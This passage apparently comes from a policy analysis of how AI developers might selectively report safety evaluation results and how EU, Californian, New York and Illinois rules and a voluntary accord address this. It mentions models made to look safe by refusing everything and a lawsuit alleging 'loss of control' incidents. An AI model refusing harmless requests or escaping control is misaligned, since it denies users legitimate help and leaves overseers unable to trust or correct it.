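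Two features of this scheme leave room for selection. Details of how evaluators drew out a model's abilities generally go only to trusted experts, although public readers need them to judge whether a reassuring result reflects a harmless model or a weak test. The Forum says that many experts want these details published, and suggests that developers could at least disclose how many hours were spent on this work. The amount a developer publishes may also depend on the result. If a model crosses a dangerous threshold, the developer may publish little more than the overall risk level. The Forum reports that some experts want developers to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, which is the kind of claim that makes release easier.

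Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) says that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it" and acknowledges that evaluations are easy to game. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* lists Anthropic's three priorities: defining what to measure before testing, checking AI judges against human experts, and reporting uncertainty. Anthropic also recommends measuring how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. A developer that reports both figures cannot make a model look safe by having it refuse everything.

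Defining the measure first has the same purpose as preregistration. But a developer could follow all three priorities and still report only the best of ten runs, unless it also fixed the number of runs in advance or reported them all.

### What the laws require

The European Union has the strongest powers to check what developers report. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardized protocols that reflect the state of the art, and to document their methods and results for the regulator. The act does not explicitly require developers to report every run. Since August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. When the Commission has a model evaluated, it chooses the evaluator and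 the configuration.

The Commission can also fine a developer that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. Because the rule covers incomplete information, it can apply to a selective answer that contains no false statement. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of €1.5 billion. If hiding some results was worth €500 million to that company, even the maximum fine would deter it only if the chance of being caught was above one in three. The rule covers replies to the Commission, not what a developer tells its own safety committee.

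California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from frontier models. A report that presented the best of ten runs as a typical result might break this rule. But the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the value of a major release. The law does not require developers to publish all their runs. It protects some employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. These provisions could help reveal a hidden result if an employee considered it serious enough to report.

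California has separately sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the attorney general says 80 incidents showed a "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The allegations concern the behaviour of OpenAI's systems and the company's priorities, not the selection of test results.

New York's legislature went further on omissions when it first passed the RAISE Act in 2025. That version would have prohibited large developers from knowingly making materially misleading statements or omissions in their safety documents. It would also have required them to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests used in a safety assessment, but not records of runs they didn't use in the assessment. The legislature later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version takes effect in January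 2027.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits starting in 2028. An audit can take place months after a release, so it will help against selective reporting mainly if the auditor examines the original test records and not just the finished report. Expecting such an examination could still discourage a developer from leaving out results.

Two Californian bills introduced in 2025 dealt with outside evaluators. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and that certification give developers a defence in some lawsuits. This defence would make a lenient certifier even more valuable to a developer, so the state would have to supervise certifiers closely. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register could help exclude dishonest auditors, but developers could still pick the most lenient of the honest ones.

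Leading developers signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI says its new assessments support its commitments under the accord. By these accounts, the companies have promised to let outsiders assess them, but not to disclose every test run or let others choose the assessor.

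A federal law could replace some of the state rules. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic. He says it would override so much state law that it might be no better than no bill. Nathan Calvin argues that it would also make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Amodei replied that some of what Calvin raised could have been handled better, but pointed out that he had publicly called in June for the government to have power to block releases.
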